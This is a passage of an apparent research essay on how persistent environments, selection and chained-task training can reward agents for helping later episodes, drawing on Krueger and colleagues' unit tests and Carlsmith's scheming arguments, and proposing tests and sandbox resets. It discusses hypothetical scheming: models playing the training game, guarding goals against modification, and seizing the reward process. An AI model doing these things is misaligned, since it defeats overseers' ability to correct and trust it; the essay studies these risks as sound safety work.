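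The effect also occurs outside reinforcement learning. In a second unit test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number stops varying on the next step, which makes it easy to predict. Ordinary training kept both guesses near zero, while population-based training often produced models that guessed high on the second number, which increased their current error but reduced their later error.

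### Why selection favored cooperation

When the interval is two steps or longer, part of the explanation is that selection has a longer horizon than the updates. Selection uses the reward on the last step, which depends on whether the learner cooperated on the step before.

This can't explain why cooperation also appeared with an interval of one step, when selection follows every reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute that result to a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it inherits. Their informal version of the reasoning is "If I'm cooperating, then I was probably cooperating on the last time-step", so the reward should be higher.

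They illustrate it with five learners, A1 to A5, that always cooperate and earn 0. The example has no gradient updates, only copying. A1 switches to defecting and earns ½, so the selection step copies it over one of the others, say A2. On the next step, A2 earns ½ because its environment still reflects its predecessor's cooperation, while A1 earns −½ because of its own earlier defection. Selection then copies A2 over A1, which changes nothing because both defect.

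Krueger and colleagues stop there and say that the cycle repeats, but under the same rules the defectors die out after a few more steps.

| Step | A1 | A2 | A3 to A5 | Selection then copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 over A2 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, +½ | Cooperate, 0 | A2 over A1 |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over A1 |
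| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over A1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over A2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over A2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | |

A defector gains once in each environment and then spoils it, so defection never spreads to more than two of the five learners. The same rules also preserve defection once everyone defects. A lone cooperator would earn −1 while the others earned −½, and selection would immediately overwrite its policy. The example therefore explains how cooperation can last in a population, but not how it starts.

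To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments, each with an algorithm that has only one of the properties. The first replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the policy to raise the total reward over the last T steps. This method has a longer horizon but doesn't compare learners by the states they inherit. As expected, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

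The other control used Q-learning, with no selection between learners. Each agent estimated an action's reward by averaging the rewards it had received for that action. It explored 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate. The discount was again zero. Of 30 agents, 10 learned to cooperate most of the time, and the others learned to defect.

To learn to cooperate, each agent had to start with one artificial memory of earning −½ from defecting, and in a state in which it had just cooperated. Without this initialization, the agents always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues haven't proved that the cooperation lasts forever, but it persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

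### When correlation is strong enough

The Q-learning result follows from a simple condition. Suppose helping costs c and gives the next rollout b. An algorithm that only compares the average reward after each action will prefer helping if

$$b\,\big[P(\text{inherits help} \mid \text{helps}) - P(\text{inherits help} \mid \text{doesn't help})\big] > c$$

We write r for the difference in brackets. Helping looks better than it is when rollouts that help are also more likely to have inherited help. In the prisoner's dilemma, b is 1 and c is ½, so r must exceed ½ for helping to look better than not helping.

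The reported numbers fit this well. In the cooperating runs, both actions had an estimated reward of about −0.07. By the reward table, the agents had therefore inherited cooperation on about 93% of the steps where they cooperated and 43% of those where they defected. These rates differ by exactly ½, which makes the two actions look equally good. They also imply that the agents cooperated on about 86% of steps, which is consistent with the 80% to 90% that Krueger and colleagues observed.

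Evolutionary biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, which predicts that costly help spreads when relatedness (r) times benefit exceeds cost. The helper script has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 10, so r needs to exceed only 0.1. With fresh samples from the current policy, r is zero, so plain REINFORCE learns to defect.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have studied a similar problem since 1969. In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if an accurate predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the dilemma as a conflict between two principles. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but people who take only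 the opaque box can expect more money.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners in problems where the reward depends on the policy as well as the action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both pays 15 or 5. The box is full with probability p, where p is the policy's probability of taking one box. Multiplying the rewards in Krueger and colleagues' dilemma by 10 and adding 10 gives the same numbers. The only difference is that whether the box is full depends on the agent's previous action in the dilemma, and directly on the policy's probabilities here.

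Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner like the Q-learning agent keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available in the environment that the policy itself creates. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, since the box is then full and taking both would yield 15 instead of 10. The only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, which yields 5 on average, although always taking one would yield 10. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one box, because it never finds out that taking both would yield more.

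The 10 cooperating agents don't contradict this, because they never settled. Their two estimates stayed nearly tied, so the preferred action could keep changing. Bell and colleagues also prove that, if exploration fades to zero, any actions that an unsettled learner continues to take a fixed share of the time must be equally good when it takes them all the time. Always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting earns −½, so the 86% mixture shouldn't last if exploration fades, provided the one-step delay in the dilemma makes no difference. Krueger and colleagues kept exploration at 10%. The cooperation they found therefore depended on the exploration schedule as well as the starting values, and neither has any obvious connection to whether an agent is myopic.

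Inherited state can also determine which of two equally easy actions is better. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent plays against an opponent that samples from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose action a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing a is ratifiable, but so is always choosing b. Coding agents in a persistent repository could face the same problem when choosing between two formats for saving notes. If earlier rollouts used the worse format, each new rollout may do best by continuing to use it, and training on each rollout's own result could leave the policy stuck with that format.

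Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients to future work, so their theorems don't directly cover the usual training of language-model agents. For policy gradients, the question is whether a rollout's actions are correlated in the data with the state it inherited.

### A recommender that changes its users

Krueger and colleagues also tested selection in a simulation of their news recommender, with 10 types of users and 10 types of articles. At each step, a user arrives and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click. The article it puts on top always increases the user's interest in that topic, and makes this type of user more or less likely to return, depending on how interesting they found the article. The network can therefore raise its accuracy by changing users' interests or by driving some users away.

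Twenty networks were trained, each with its own copy of the user population, and the experiment was repeated 20 times with and without population-based training, which selected networks by accuracy every 10 steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, and both the mix of users and their interests changed faster. Interests also changed more overall.

Better predictions could explain part of this, since a more accurate network will change its users sooner. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks at the same accuracy. The networks trained with selection changed their users less than the others did below 60% accuracy, and more above it. Krueger and colleagues take this to suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

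The evidence is limited because the simulation makes every network change its users to some degree, and the paper calls the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. The 60% threshold probably doesn't apply to other systems. But if the general pattern does, a developer who looks for these effects only in early, weak versions of a policy could miss them.

### Selection and correlation in agent training

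Neither effect appears to have been measured in the training of language-model agents. The examples below are calculations for choices a developer might make. They use the helper script that lowers the current rollout's reward by 1 and raises the next rollout's by 10.

**Choosing between checkpoints or runs.** Developers save versions of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and may also train several runs with different settings. If they score each one in a directory that persists between rollouts, a policy that leaves scripts with probability p averages 9p, so choosing the highest average favors leaving scripts, just as population-based training favors cooperating. If the directory resets after each rollout, the average is −p, and the same choice favors leaving fewer scripts. The result depends on whether state persists during evaluation, even if training used fresh sandboxes throughout.

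A developer can let an agent attempt chains of tasks, discard the failed chains, and train the policy to imitate the rest. On average, this gives the same gradient as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a successful chain and 0 for a failed one, even if the developer thinks of the filtering as data cleaning.

Suppose each of two tasks has a 50% pass rate. Leaving a script in the first lowers that task's pass rate to 45% but raises the second's to 70%. A chain with a script then passes both tasks 31.5% of the time, compared with 25% without one. The table shows how often the policy leaves scripts if it starts at 10%, fits the filtered data exactly, and generates new data for each round.

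| Round of fine-tuning | Developer keeps every first task that passed | Developer keeps chains where both tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 26.1% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 52.8% |

Both columns could start from the same rollouts. Whether scripts become rare or common depends only on whether the developer filters single tasks or whole chains.

A developer could run eight attempts at a task from one snapshot and start the next task from the best resulting repository. If "best" means the highest score on the current task, the chosen repository will almost never contain a helper script, because writing one lowers the score by a point. The developer could instead try the next task from each of the eight repositories and keep the one that works best, which preserves a script whenever at least one attempt left one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of leaving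 a script, this happens 57% of the time.

The choice itself does not change the weights in either case. It only changes what later rollouts find, which training then teaches the policy to use. The choice affects how often the policy writes scripts only if the developer also trains on the attempts that produced the chosen repositories, which is another form of filtering. But even without any change to the weights, notes that help a repository get chosen will become more common if agents tend to copy and extend the notes they find.

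**Workers with different versions of the policy.** Workers may run different versions of the policy, each in its own persistent directory, as in the earlier example with leaving rates of 90% and 10%. An uncorrected update that pools their rollouts can favor scripts. In this case, r is the variance of the leaving rate across versions divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average leaving rate.

In that example, r is 0.64, far above the 0.1 at which the update starts to favor scripts. But successive versions in a real run are probably much closer together. At 52% and 48%, r is 0.0016, so the benefit of a script would have to be 625 times the loss from writing it. This would become a problem only if the workers diverged a lot, for example because some had fallen far behind.

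**Replayed data.** Some training methods reuse old rollouts, which also come from earlier versions of the policy. If the leaving rate fell steadily from 50% to 10% while the agents used one directory, and the developer trains on all of that data without correction, r is about 0.06. The update still discourages scripts, but less strongly (0.08 instead of 0.21), and it would favor them if their benefit were more than about 16 times the reward lost by leaving them. The Q-learning agents are an extreme case because their estimates average over their entire history.

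### How strong selection is compared with gradient descent

Carlsmith thinks these outer loops could create pressure across episodes, but that they may be much weaker than gradient descent. In an example he credits to Mark Xu, a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the final game. If an agent could do better in the final game by sacrificing earlier ones, this process would select at least somewhat for doing so.

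The helper script example shows how weak this selection can be. Suppose a developer trains several runs that leave scripts about 10% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs. In a persistent directory, these differences change a run's average score by about 0.18 points. If everything else that varies between runs changes the score by about 2 points, those other differences mostly determine which run scores best. Choosing the best of four runs then raises the expected rate of leaving scripts by only 0.2 percentage points, and choosing the best of 1,000 raises it by 0.6.

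The learners in the unit test had no other skills to differ in, so selection had little besides cooperation to act on. Selection also happened repeatedly during training. Its effects could accumulate in language models too if the copies diverged enough between rounds, but training hundreds of large models in parallel is expensive. Carlsmith's view seems right for choosing between a few finished runs.

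The expectation that selection between policies is weaker than the rest of training doesn't apply to fine-tuning on successful chains, where the filter determines which actions gradient descent reinforces. The same is true of training on data pooled from different policy versions. In both cases selection acts through the gradient, so there is no reason to expect it to be weaker.

The choice of training method is a harder case. Carlsmith mentions "grad student descent", in which researchers try many algorithms and keep what works, and considers it too weak to matter much when estimating how likely scheming is. But suppose a team trains agents in a persistent directory and rewards each rollout for its own result. As the agents stop leaving scripts for later rollouts, the average score falls. The team would probably look for a way to raise it again, and crediting rollouts with later rewards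 would work. Gradient descent would then teach the agents to prepare for later rollouts, so a single choice by the team would have a large effect. Jiang and colleagues deliberately credit later rewards in LaMer to encourage exploration, but a team that only wanted a better score could end up doing the same.

### Tests on language models

Nobody appears to have published a version of these unit tests with a language model as the learner, or an experiment that applies population-based training to language-model agents in a persistent environment. Related experiments do not update the weights. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose outputs change the world and so affect their later outputs. It finds that a model can pursue an objective through such a loop and cause harmful side effects while in use, without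 further training. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) examines whether groups of agents learn to cooperate over many generations of deployment when each has an incentive to defect. This is closer to population-based training, but it doesn't test what weight updates reward.

The forum post *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the researchers behind the original experiments, proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma to a pretrained language model. It reports no results and raises two difficulties. The unit test evaluates learning algorithms rather than trained models, so it isn't clear how to tell a pretrained model what its goal is. The model might also cooperate only because it imitates people in its training data who plan ahead. One suggestion in the discussion below the post was to use a carefully designed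 artificial language, to give the model less to imitate.

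## Whether training on chains produces goals that outlast the chain

When training credits an action on one task with the rewards of later tasks, as in LaMer and SkillOS, the incentivized episode by definition includes those tasks. This doesn't show that the policy will develop goals about what happens after the chain. Training updates don't depend on anything after the last rewarded task, so claiming that it will requires an argument about which goals training tends to produce when several would earn the same reward.

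Carlsmith argues that training with month-long episodes directly punishes a model for ignoring consequences within the month, but gives it no more reason to care about the distant future than training with five-minute episodes does. Longer episodes can still be more dangerous, because a model that wants only reward on the episode has a reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so would increase that reward before the episode ends. An agent working through a chain of long software projects would have days to carry out such a plan, while an agent fixing a single bug would have minutes.

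### Chains whose end the agent can't see

Suppose a developer gives each chain a 10% chance of ending after every task, so that chains average ten tasks, and gives each action full credit for all rewards up to the end of the chain. Leaving a helper script then changes the return by 0.9 × 10 − 1 = +8 on average, because there is a next task only 90% of the time. The agent gets no warning before the last task, so it does best by leaving a script every time. If chains averaged two tasks, the change would still be +4.

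An agent that wants the highest total reward within the chain will behave this way, and so will one that wants the highest total reward over all time. Their behavior and rewards are identical, so the reward alone can't favor one goal over the other. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that motives that look the same in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment.

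The goal the policy ends up with then depends on which is easier for training to reach. The forum post *Non-myopia stories* argues that long-term goals are simpler because they don't need a duration. For example, collecting stamps forever is simpler than collecting them until 11:59 tonight. The argument seems somewhat stronger for chains with a hidden end, since a goal limited to the chain would refer to an event that the agent gets no warning of.

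A goal can be limited without having a time limit. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that cares whether its answer is honest but not what the answer leads to. A coding agent might similarly want to pass the current tests and leave a working test suite, without caring what anyone later does with the suite.

A chain with a hidden end also still ends. In this example, the chance that the chain is still running k tasks later is 0.9 to the power k. Suppose an investment gives up 1 point now and returns 10 points at a single later task. It raises average reward only if that task is at most 21 tasks away. A policy that acted as if the chain would always continue would therefore lose reward on investments that return too late. Training corrects this only if the tasks offer such investments, and ordinary bug fixes probably offer few.

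### Chains whose end the agent can see

An agent that can tell which task is the last one learns to stop leaving scripts there, like the third rollout under LaMer's formula. We would expect this from an agent whose goal ends with the chain. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls it incoherent for an agent to choose actions that can't have an effect by the deadline at which it evaluates outcomes.

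The effect doesn't spread backward through the chain, because a script left on the ninth task helps with the tenth whether or not the agent leaves another one there. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known final round, by contrast, defection in the last round removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Learning to stop on the last task doesn't show that the agent's goal is limited to the chain, because an agent with an unlimited goal may have the same reason to stop.

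| What the agent knows on the last task | Goal limited to the chain | Goal with no end date | Does training favor the limited goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the chain ending | Leaves a script | Leaves a script | No |
| The chain is ending, and the developer will delete the directory | Leaves none | Leaves none | No |
| The chain is ending, and another chain will use the directory | Leaves none | Leaves a script | Yes, by 1 point |

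Training can shape whether an agent cares about the next chain only in the case in the last row, which developers usually avoid by clearing the environment between chains. Clearing prevents the agent from affecting the next chain, but it also removes the occasions on which training would penalize the agent for caring about that chain.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 forum post, makes a similar argument about models that want reward for its own sake. Some might want only the reward that reinforces their current action, while others might want reward for every copy with the same weights. If several copies work on one codebase and each earns reward for its own subtask, a copy that helps the others lowers its own reward, so training discourages the broader motive. If episodes are isolated, the broader motive may survive because it never lowers a copy's score.

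The post also considers goal-guarding, in which a model suppresses a motive during training to keep it from being changed. For near-future reward-seekers, it gives a 55% probability to wanting reward only on the episode, 25% to wanting it more broadly and guarding that goal, and 20% to wanting it more broadly without guarding it. These estimates are tentative, and much of the case for episode-only reward-seeking rests on an expectation that training episodes will increasingly interact, which assumes a separate reward for each subtask. If the developer rewards the whole chain instead, training encourages helping other copies within the chain.

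An agent that cares only about its own episode might still act in ways that benefit later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 from the next episode. Each agent is 9 points better off if all of them refrain than if all of them press, so an agent could refrain because it reasons that its predecessor will choose as it does. The own-reward update would still discourage refraining on average, whatever reasoning led to it.

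### Carlsmith's two routes to longer goals

Carlsmith says a model plays the training game if it understands that it is in training and deliberately aims for reward, as a schemer does. He distinguishes two ways a model may develop goals that extend past the episode. They may arise for reasons unrelated to the training game, or because having them leads the model to play it.

On the first route, the longer goal happens to lead to good enough performance in training. The model might come to want gold coins for all time before it knows that other episodes exist. Once it understands its situation, it may see that it can get the most coins by scoring well, surviving training unchanged and pursuing them later. The goal can also appear after the model understands training. A model trained to do science might develop a general wish to understand the universe, and only later realize that playing the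 training game would serve that goal.

Carlsmith's main reason to expect goals that outlast the episode is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model with five minutes to solve a math problem may still care whether someone solves it afterward. His main reason for doubt is that training penalizes such a goal whenever it reduces reward on the episode. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century would score badly.

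For coding agents, a goal of this kind might be to keep the codebase healthy. How training affects it depends on how the developer sets up and rewards the tasks. In a fresh sandbox, pursuing the goal rarely lowers the agent's reward, because there is no later work to prepare for. In a persistent directory where each rollout earns only its own reward, it lowers the agent's reward whenever the agent spends effort on later rollouts. On a chain with one shared reward, it earns reward on every task but the last. Chained training therefore seems more likely than the other two setups to reinforce a goal that turns out to have no end date, even though the credit stops at the end of the chain.

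Carlsmith also thinks that longer episodes make such goals at least somewhat more likely, though he admits that part of this view is a hazy intuition. A model trained on longer episodes would get more practice reasoning about distant consequences, which might later support scheming. The simplicity argument doesn't obviously help, because it isn't clear that "five minutes" is a simpler limit than "a month." Simplicity may favor goals without a time limit over goals with one, but that is no reason to expect ten-task chains to produce more unlimited goals than three-task chains.

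A model may also not measure time as its developers do. Carlsmith suggests that it might use steps in a simulated environment or tokens in a conversation, and that limits in these units may not translate neatly into calendar time. He thinks this uncertainty makes goals that extend past the episode more likely. An agent trained on chains might measure time in tasks. If it learned to prepare for "the remaining tasks" and then received tasks indefinitely in deployment, the same goal would extend much further than it did in training.

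On the second route, gradient descent produces the longer goal because scheming improves the score. Suppose a model has a short-term drive, such as curiosity, that doesn't quite match what training rewards. Gradient descent could correct the drive, or it could extend the drive so far into the future that the model plays the training game to protect it. But gradient descent finds only improvements that it can reach through tiny changes to the weights. A slightly longer-lasting curiosity may not lead to scheming, especially if the model still couldn't escape modification within that time. Carlsmith compares this to making a tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and thereby turning him into someone devoted to the far future. He doesn't rule the route out, since intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, as they were for the evolution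 of eyes.

Chained training might make some of these small steps easier. A developer who trains on 8 sessions, then 16, then 32, as Yan and colleagues did with conversations, rewards the policy for planning further ahead at each stage. A policy that already plans across 32 sessions needs a smaller change to plan beyond the chain than one that plans for a single task. But training doesn't reward that last change unless the model also understands training well enough to game it, so chains don't remove the main obstacle.

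Before a model understands its situation, developers can train against the goal of getting coins over all time by offering the model a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalizing it for waiting. Carlsmith warns that once a model with this goal understands its situation, it might take the coins now as part of its strategy, and the training would no longer change the goal.

### The dispute over the incentivized episode

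Carlsmith says that training "by definition" doesn't directly pressure a model to have goals that extend past the incentivized episode. A commenter on Carlsmith's LessWrong post about episodes argues that no definition can establish this. The commenter agrees that only what happens within the episode can cause an update, but says this doesn't mean the update encourages the model to care only about the episode. The commenter would prefer the term "incentivizing episode," because it identifies the episode as the source of the incentives and leaves open what they encourage.

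The commenter imagines a developer with excellent tools for reading a model's internal workings. Before some time t, the developer rewards internal patterns that indicate concern for what happens after t. Every reward arrives before t, but the training is designed to make the model care about what comes later. The example is extreme, and the commenter expects subtler versions to be harder to notice.

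The comment also rejects the emphasis on "direct" pressure. Keeping a number x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two you adjust. Similarly, an update changes the weights, which determine behavior both on the episode and beyond it. On this view, the pressure toward a goal that extends beyond the episode depends on how reliably good performance on the episode goes together with such a goal. Good performance may rarely *require* such a goal, but the commenter expects that it often makes one more likely. Adversarial training might overcome this kind of pressure.

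Carlsmith has not replied under the post, but he concedes part of the commenter's point in the post itself. He writes that a longer-term goal might earn more reward than a shorter-term one, for example because it is simpler and frees up the model's capacity for other things. He says it is then more natural to describe training as directly pressuring the model toward the longer-term goal. He still classes the goal as extending past the episode, because no update responds to consequences beyond it. He and the commenter seem to agree about most of the facts, but the commenter is right that the definition alone can't show that there is no such pressure.

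In chained training, the objection does not affect the first claim, because credit across the chain still determines which consequences can affect the update. But it does mean that training can encourage goals that extend past the point where credit ends. A policy does well on a chain by documenting its changes, repairing broken tests and leaving the repository in good order. It is an empirical question whether policies that care about the codebase indefinitely do these things more reliably than policies that track how many tasks remain. If they do, training will favor them without any reward from beyond the chain.

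The helper script showed the opposite mismatch, since it can change a later update without creating pressure to leave scripts. Causal sensitivity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a training pressure, but it is still a useful starting point for working out where credit can be assigned.

### Exploration without credit for later episodes

An agent's behavior can be a misleading guide to what its training rewarded. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment that tested whether an agent would learn to explore, meaning to act in order to gain information, if training rewarded it only for scoring points. Rentschler and Roberts expected this to require an environment that repeats, a memory of past episodes, and training that credits actions for rewards in later episodes.

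They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to estimate the value of each available action. One environment was a three-armed bandit, a choice between three slot machines with different, unknown chances of paying out. The other was Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes and earns more for getting there faster. The same machines or grid stayed in place for a block of episodes. After each episode, a new block began with probability 1/n, so blocks averaged n episodes and ended at random, as in the hidden-length chains above. The model's context held its recent actions, observations and rewards, including those from earlier episodes.

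A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches an agent that already knows the best choice. On the bandit, the agent scored 0.70 when blocks averaged 30 episodes, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. As expected, the agent's score fell to 0.04 when blocks averaged one episode and to −0.05 when its memory held only 32 tokens.

To remove the third, Rentschler and Roberts set the discount between episodes to zero, so that training credited each choice only with its own episode's reward. On the bandit, the agent still explored, with no appreciable loss in performance. On Frozen Lake, the agent scored 0.41 without credit for later episodes and 0.67 with it.

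Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent was doing something close to Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible payout rate for each machine and plays the machine with the highest draw. Machines that the agent has rarely tried have a wide range of plausible rates, so they sometimes get the highest draw. A language model's estimates may vary with the details of its context in a way that resembles these random draws. They say they haven't established this mechanism theoretically.

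A simpler explanation for some of the behavior may be that the agent maximizes only its next reward. If a machine's payout rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, its expected payout is 1/2 before any tries and 1/3 after one failure. Such an agent will therefore leave a machine that fails on its first try for an untried one, gaining information as a side effect. The researchers also measured exploration partly by how much the agent's choices varied across trials that began with randomly generated histories. If the histories differed between trials, this agent's choices would vary too, and they would vary less as evidence accumulated.

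Training did not reward the bandit agent for helping its later episodes, though its behavior alone might have suggested that it did. The Frozen Lake comparison is more informative because its training runs differed only in the credit given for later episodes. Without that credit, about 60% of the score remained. Similarly, the useful files that coding agents leave behind may only be by-products of their own work, so the files alone don't show that training rewarded the agents for helping later episodes.

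Rentschler and Roberts's experiment doesn't test for goals that outlast a block. During training, credit stopped at each block's boundary, and the agent had no chance to give up reward in one block for the sake of the next.

### Tests on language models

Nobody appears to have trained language models on chains of different lengths and then tested whether they give up reward for tasks beyond the end of the chain. Recent work on training horizons mostly measures skill. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* uses tasks that share decision rules and differ only in how many actions they require. Increasing the length alone made training unstable, while models trained on shorter versions did better on longer ones. *h1* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to start with short tasks. In its simplified model, the chance of any reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps,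 so training directly on long tasks gives almost no signal at first.

These results show that ability can extend past the training horizon. An agent that learned on 10-step tasks and can complete a 50-step task doesn't necessarily have goals that extend past step 50, or even prefer the longer task. The finding still matters for scheming, because a goal that outlasts the chain has little effect unless the agent can plan that far. It also means that developers can't rely on short training chains to prevent an agent from planning over long ones.

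*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates short-term from long-term answers. Shifting the activity along this direction also changed the model's answers to a different kind of question, in which a user asks whether to take one sum now or another after a delay (768 questions per condition). This suggests that the model has a fairly general representation of time preference that an intervention can change. But the model was advising a user about the user's money, so the result doesn't show what it would sacrifice to improve its own later scores, or how its training horizon affected this.

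Work on reward-seeking comes closer to studying motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what a model believes about its graders and observe whether its behavior changes to match. A post from the same project, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, describes training the model on synthetic documents to instill these beliefs. The post distinguishes *terminal* reward-seeking, in which the model tries to please the grader with no further motive, from *instrumental* reward-seeking, in which it does so to achieve something else later. All of the project's results are consistent with both. They also don't show how far ahead a terminal reward-seeker looks, since a model that wants reward only on the current chain and one that wants it on every later chain would both have reason to follow the grader.

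## Testing for cross-episode incentives and removing them

The training setup determines whether an agent is rewarded for helping later rollouts, so a team can check for this incentive without knowing the agent's goals. The team can start by reading its own code and making two lists.

### Two lists

The first list contains everything one rollout can write that can affect a later one. For a coding agent, this includes files, installed packages, caches, running processes, accounts on other services and stored notes. It also includes records such as the success rates that a task generator uses to choose later tasks.

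The second list contains every place where a later rollout's reward can change how the update treats an earlier action or the policy that took it.

| Place | How a later reward gets in | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The code adds rewards from beyond the end of the task | Whether a terminal mark separates the tasks, and what discount applies across the boundary |
| Value estimate | The estimate at a cut-off includes the next rollout's reward | Whether the value model trained on several rollouts joined into one stream |
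| Baseline | The group average includes rewards that the rollout's own leftovers changed | Whether members of a group share an environment |
| Filter | The code keeps or discards a rollout because of how a later one went | Whether the rule uses results from more than one task |
| Selection | The team picks a checkpoint or run by scores earned in inherited environments | Whether directories persist during evaluation |
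| Mixed data | Policy versions that leave useful files earn more, so the update reinforces their habits | Whether each version has its own directory, and whether the update corrects for the version |

A cross-episode incentive needs an entry in both lists, and the two entries must connect the same rollouts. Suppose eight attempts at a bug start from copies of one snapshot, the update compares each attempt's return with the group average, and the next task starts from one of the resulting directories. The directory belongs on the first list, but the group average doesn't belong on the second, because no attempt in the group inherits anything from another. If the developer adds the next task's reward to the return, both lists have an entry for the same pair of rollouts, and the agent has a reason to prepare the directory for the next task.

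Reading the code should find most of the items on the second list. The first list is harder to complete because a team may not know about every cache or shared service. A team can check it by having one rollout write a unique string everywhere it can, then searching for that string from the next rollout. This test would miss carryover through success rates or the habits of live users, because neither contains a copy of the string.

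### A unit test for agents

A team can also measure the incentive by extending Krueger and colleagues' unit test to a language-model agent. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, so what follows is a proposal.

The test needs an action that lowers the current rollout's reward and raises the next one's, such as writing a script that sets up a slow test suite. The team should first measure both effects. To measure the benefit, it can start some rollouts from a snapshot that contains the script and others from one that doesn't. To measure the loss, it can require the script in some rollouts and forbid it in others. Smaller effects take more rollouts to measure. If the pass rate is near 50%, measuring a 20-point benefit with a standard error of 5 points takes about 200 rollouts per condition, while measuring a 5-point loss with a standard error of 1.25 points takes about 3,200. A task with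 a larger loss is therefore easier to test.

The team then trains the same starting model in three ways.

| Training run | Where each rollout's starting directory comes from | Reward credited to the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | The previous rollout in the same run | As in normal training |
| Control | A copy of what a rollout in the inheritance run left behind | As in normal training |
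| Sensitivity check | The previous rollout in the same run | As in normal training, plus the next rollout's reward |

Agents in the control run find as many scripts as agents in the inheritance run, but the developer discards whatever they write. Starting every control episode from a clean directory would be simpler, but those agents would never see a script, and agents may write more scripts when they find some to copy.

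The team tracks how often agents write the script. If the rate ends up higher in the inheritance run than in the control, training is rewarding the script for its effect on later rollouts. If it ends up lower, training is penalizing that effect, as a group average over rollouts in one directory would, and the team should repeat the test with an action that harms the next rollout. If the rates match, the result is informative only if the rate rises in the sensitivity check. Otherwise, the agents may have been unable to learn the connection.

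If the agent almost never writes the script, training has few examples of it to reinforce or discourage, so the team may need a prompt that makes the agent write it about half the time at the start. Such prompts can have side effects. Google DeepMind researchers told a model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement in training, and they thought this affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

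One training run of each kind isn't enough. In the Q-learning experiment, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate, so three runs would have shown no cooperation about 30% of the time, and ten runs about 2% of the time. The team should also repeat the test as the model improves, since in the news recommender the effect appeared only in the more accurate networks. The test measures what the training method rewards, so a model could pass it and still have goals that extend beyond an episode.

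### Replacing the environment instead of cleaning it

The most direct remedy is to remove the ways state can carry over between episodes. Starting every rollout in a fresh sandbox removes most of them. Developers who reuse sandboxes need a reset that restores everything, and cleaning up in place often doesn't.

Tan and colleagues describe a project whose build command deletes old build outputs and then runs the tests. In an ordinary container, the command failed in 5 of 7 runs because one part of the project was still writing to a directory that another part was trying to delete. They fixed this by running the two steps separately. A script that cleans a reused sandbox could fail for the same reason if the previous rollout left a process running.

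Resetting only the repository has a similar weakness. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring sandboxes, reports that two widely used agent frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset the repository with Git. This undoes edits to files, but any process that keeps running also keeps the old state in memory. The alternative is to save one prepared environment and restore it for each rollout. In *DeltaBox*'s comparison of existing methods, file-system snapshots take 10 to 100 milliseconds but omit the memory of running processes, while snapshots of a small virtual machine capture that memory and take 0.2 to 2 seconds.

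*CUA-Sandbox* (2026), which is for agents that operate desktop software, reduces the work further. Applications keep running and serve many environments, and each environment keeps its own state in a private capsule. A reset replaces only the capsule. This is safe as long as the capsule contains everything an agent can change, so the search for a unique string would be especially useful.

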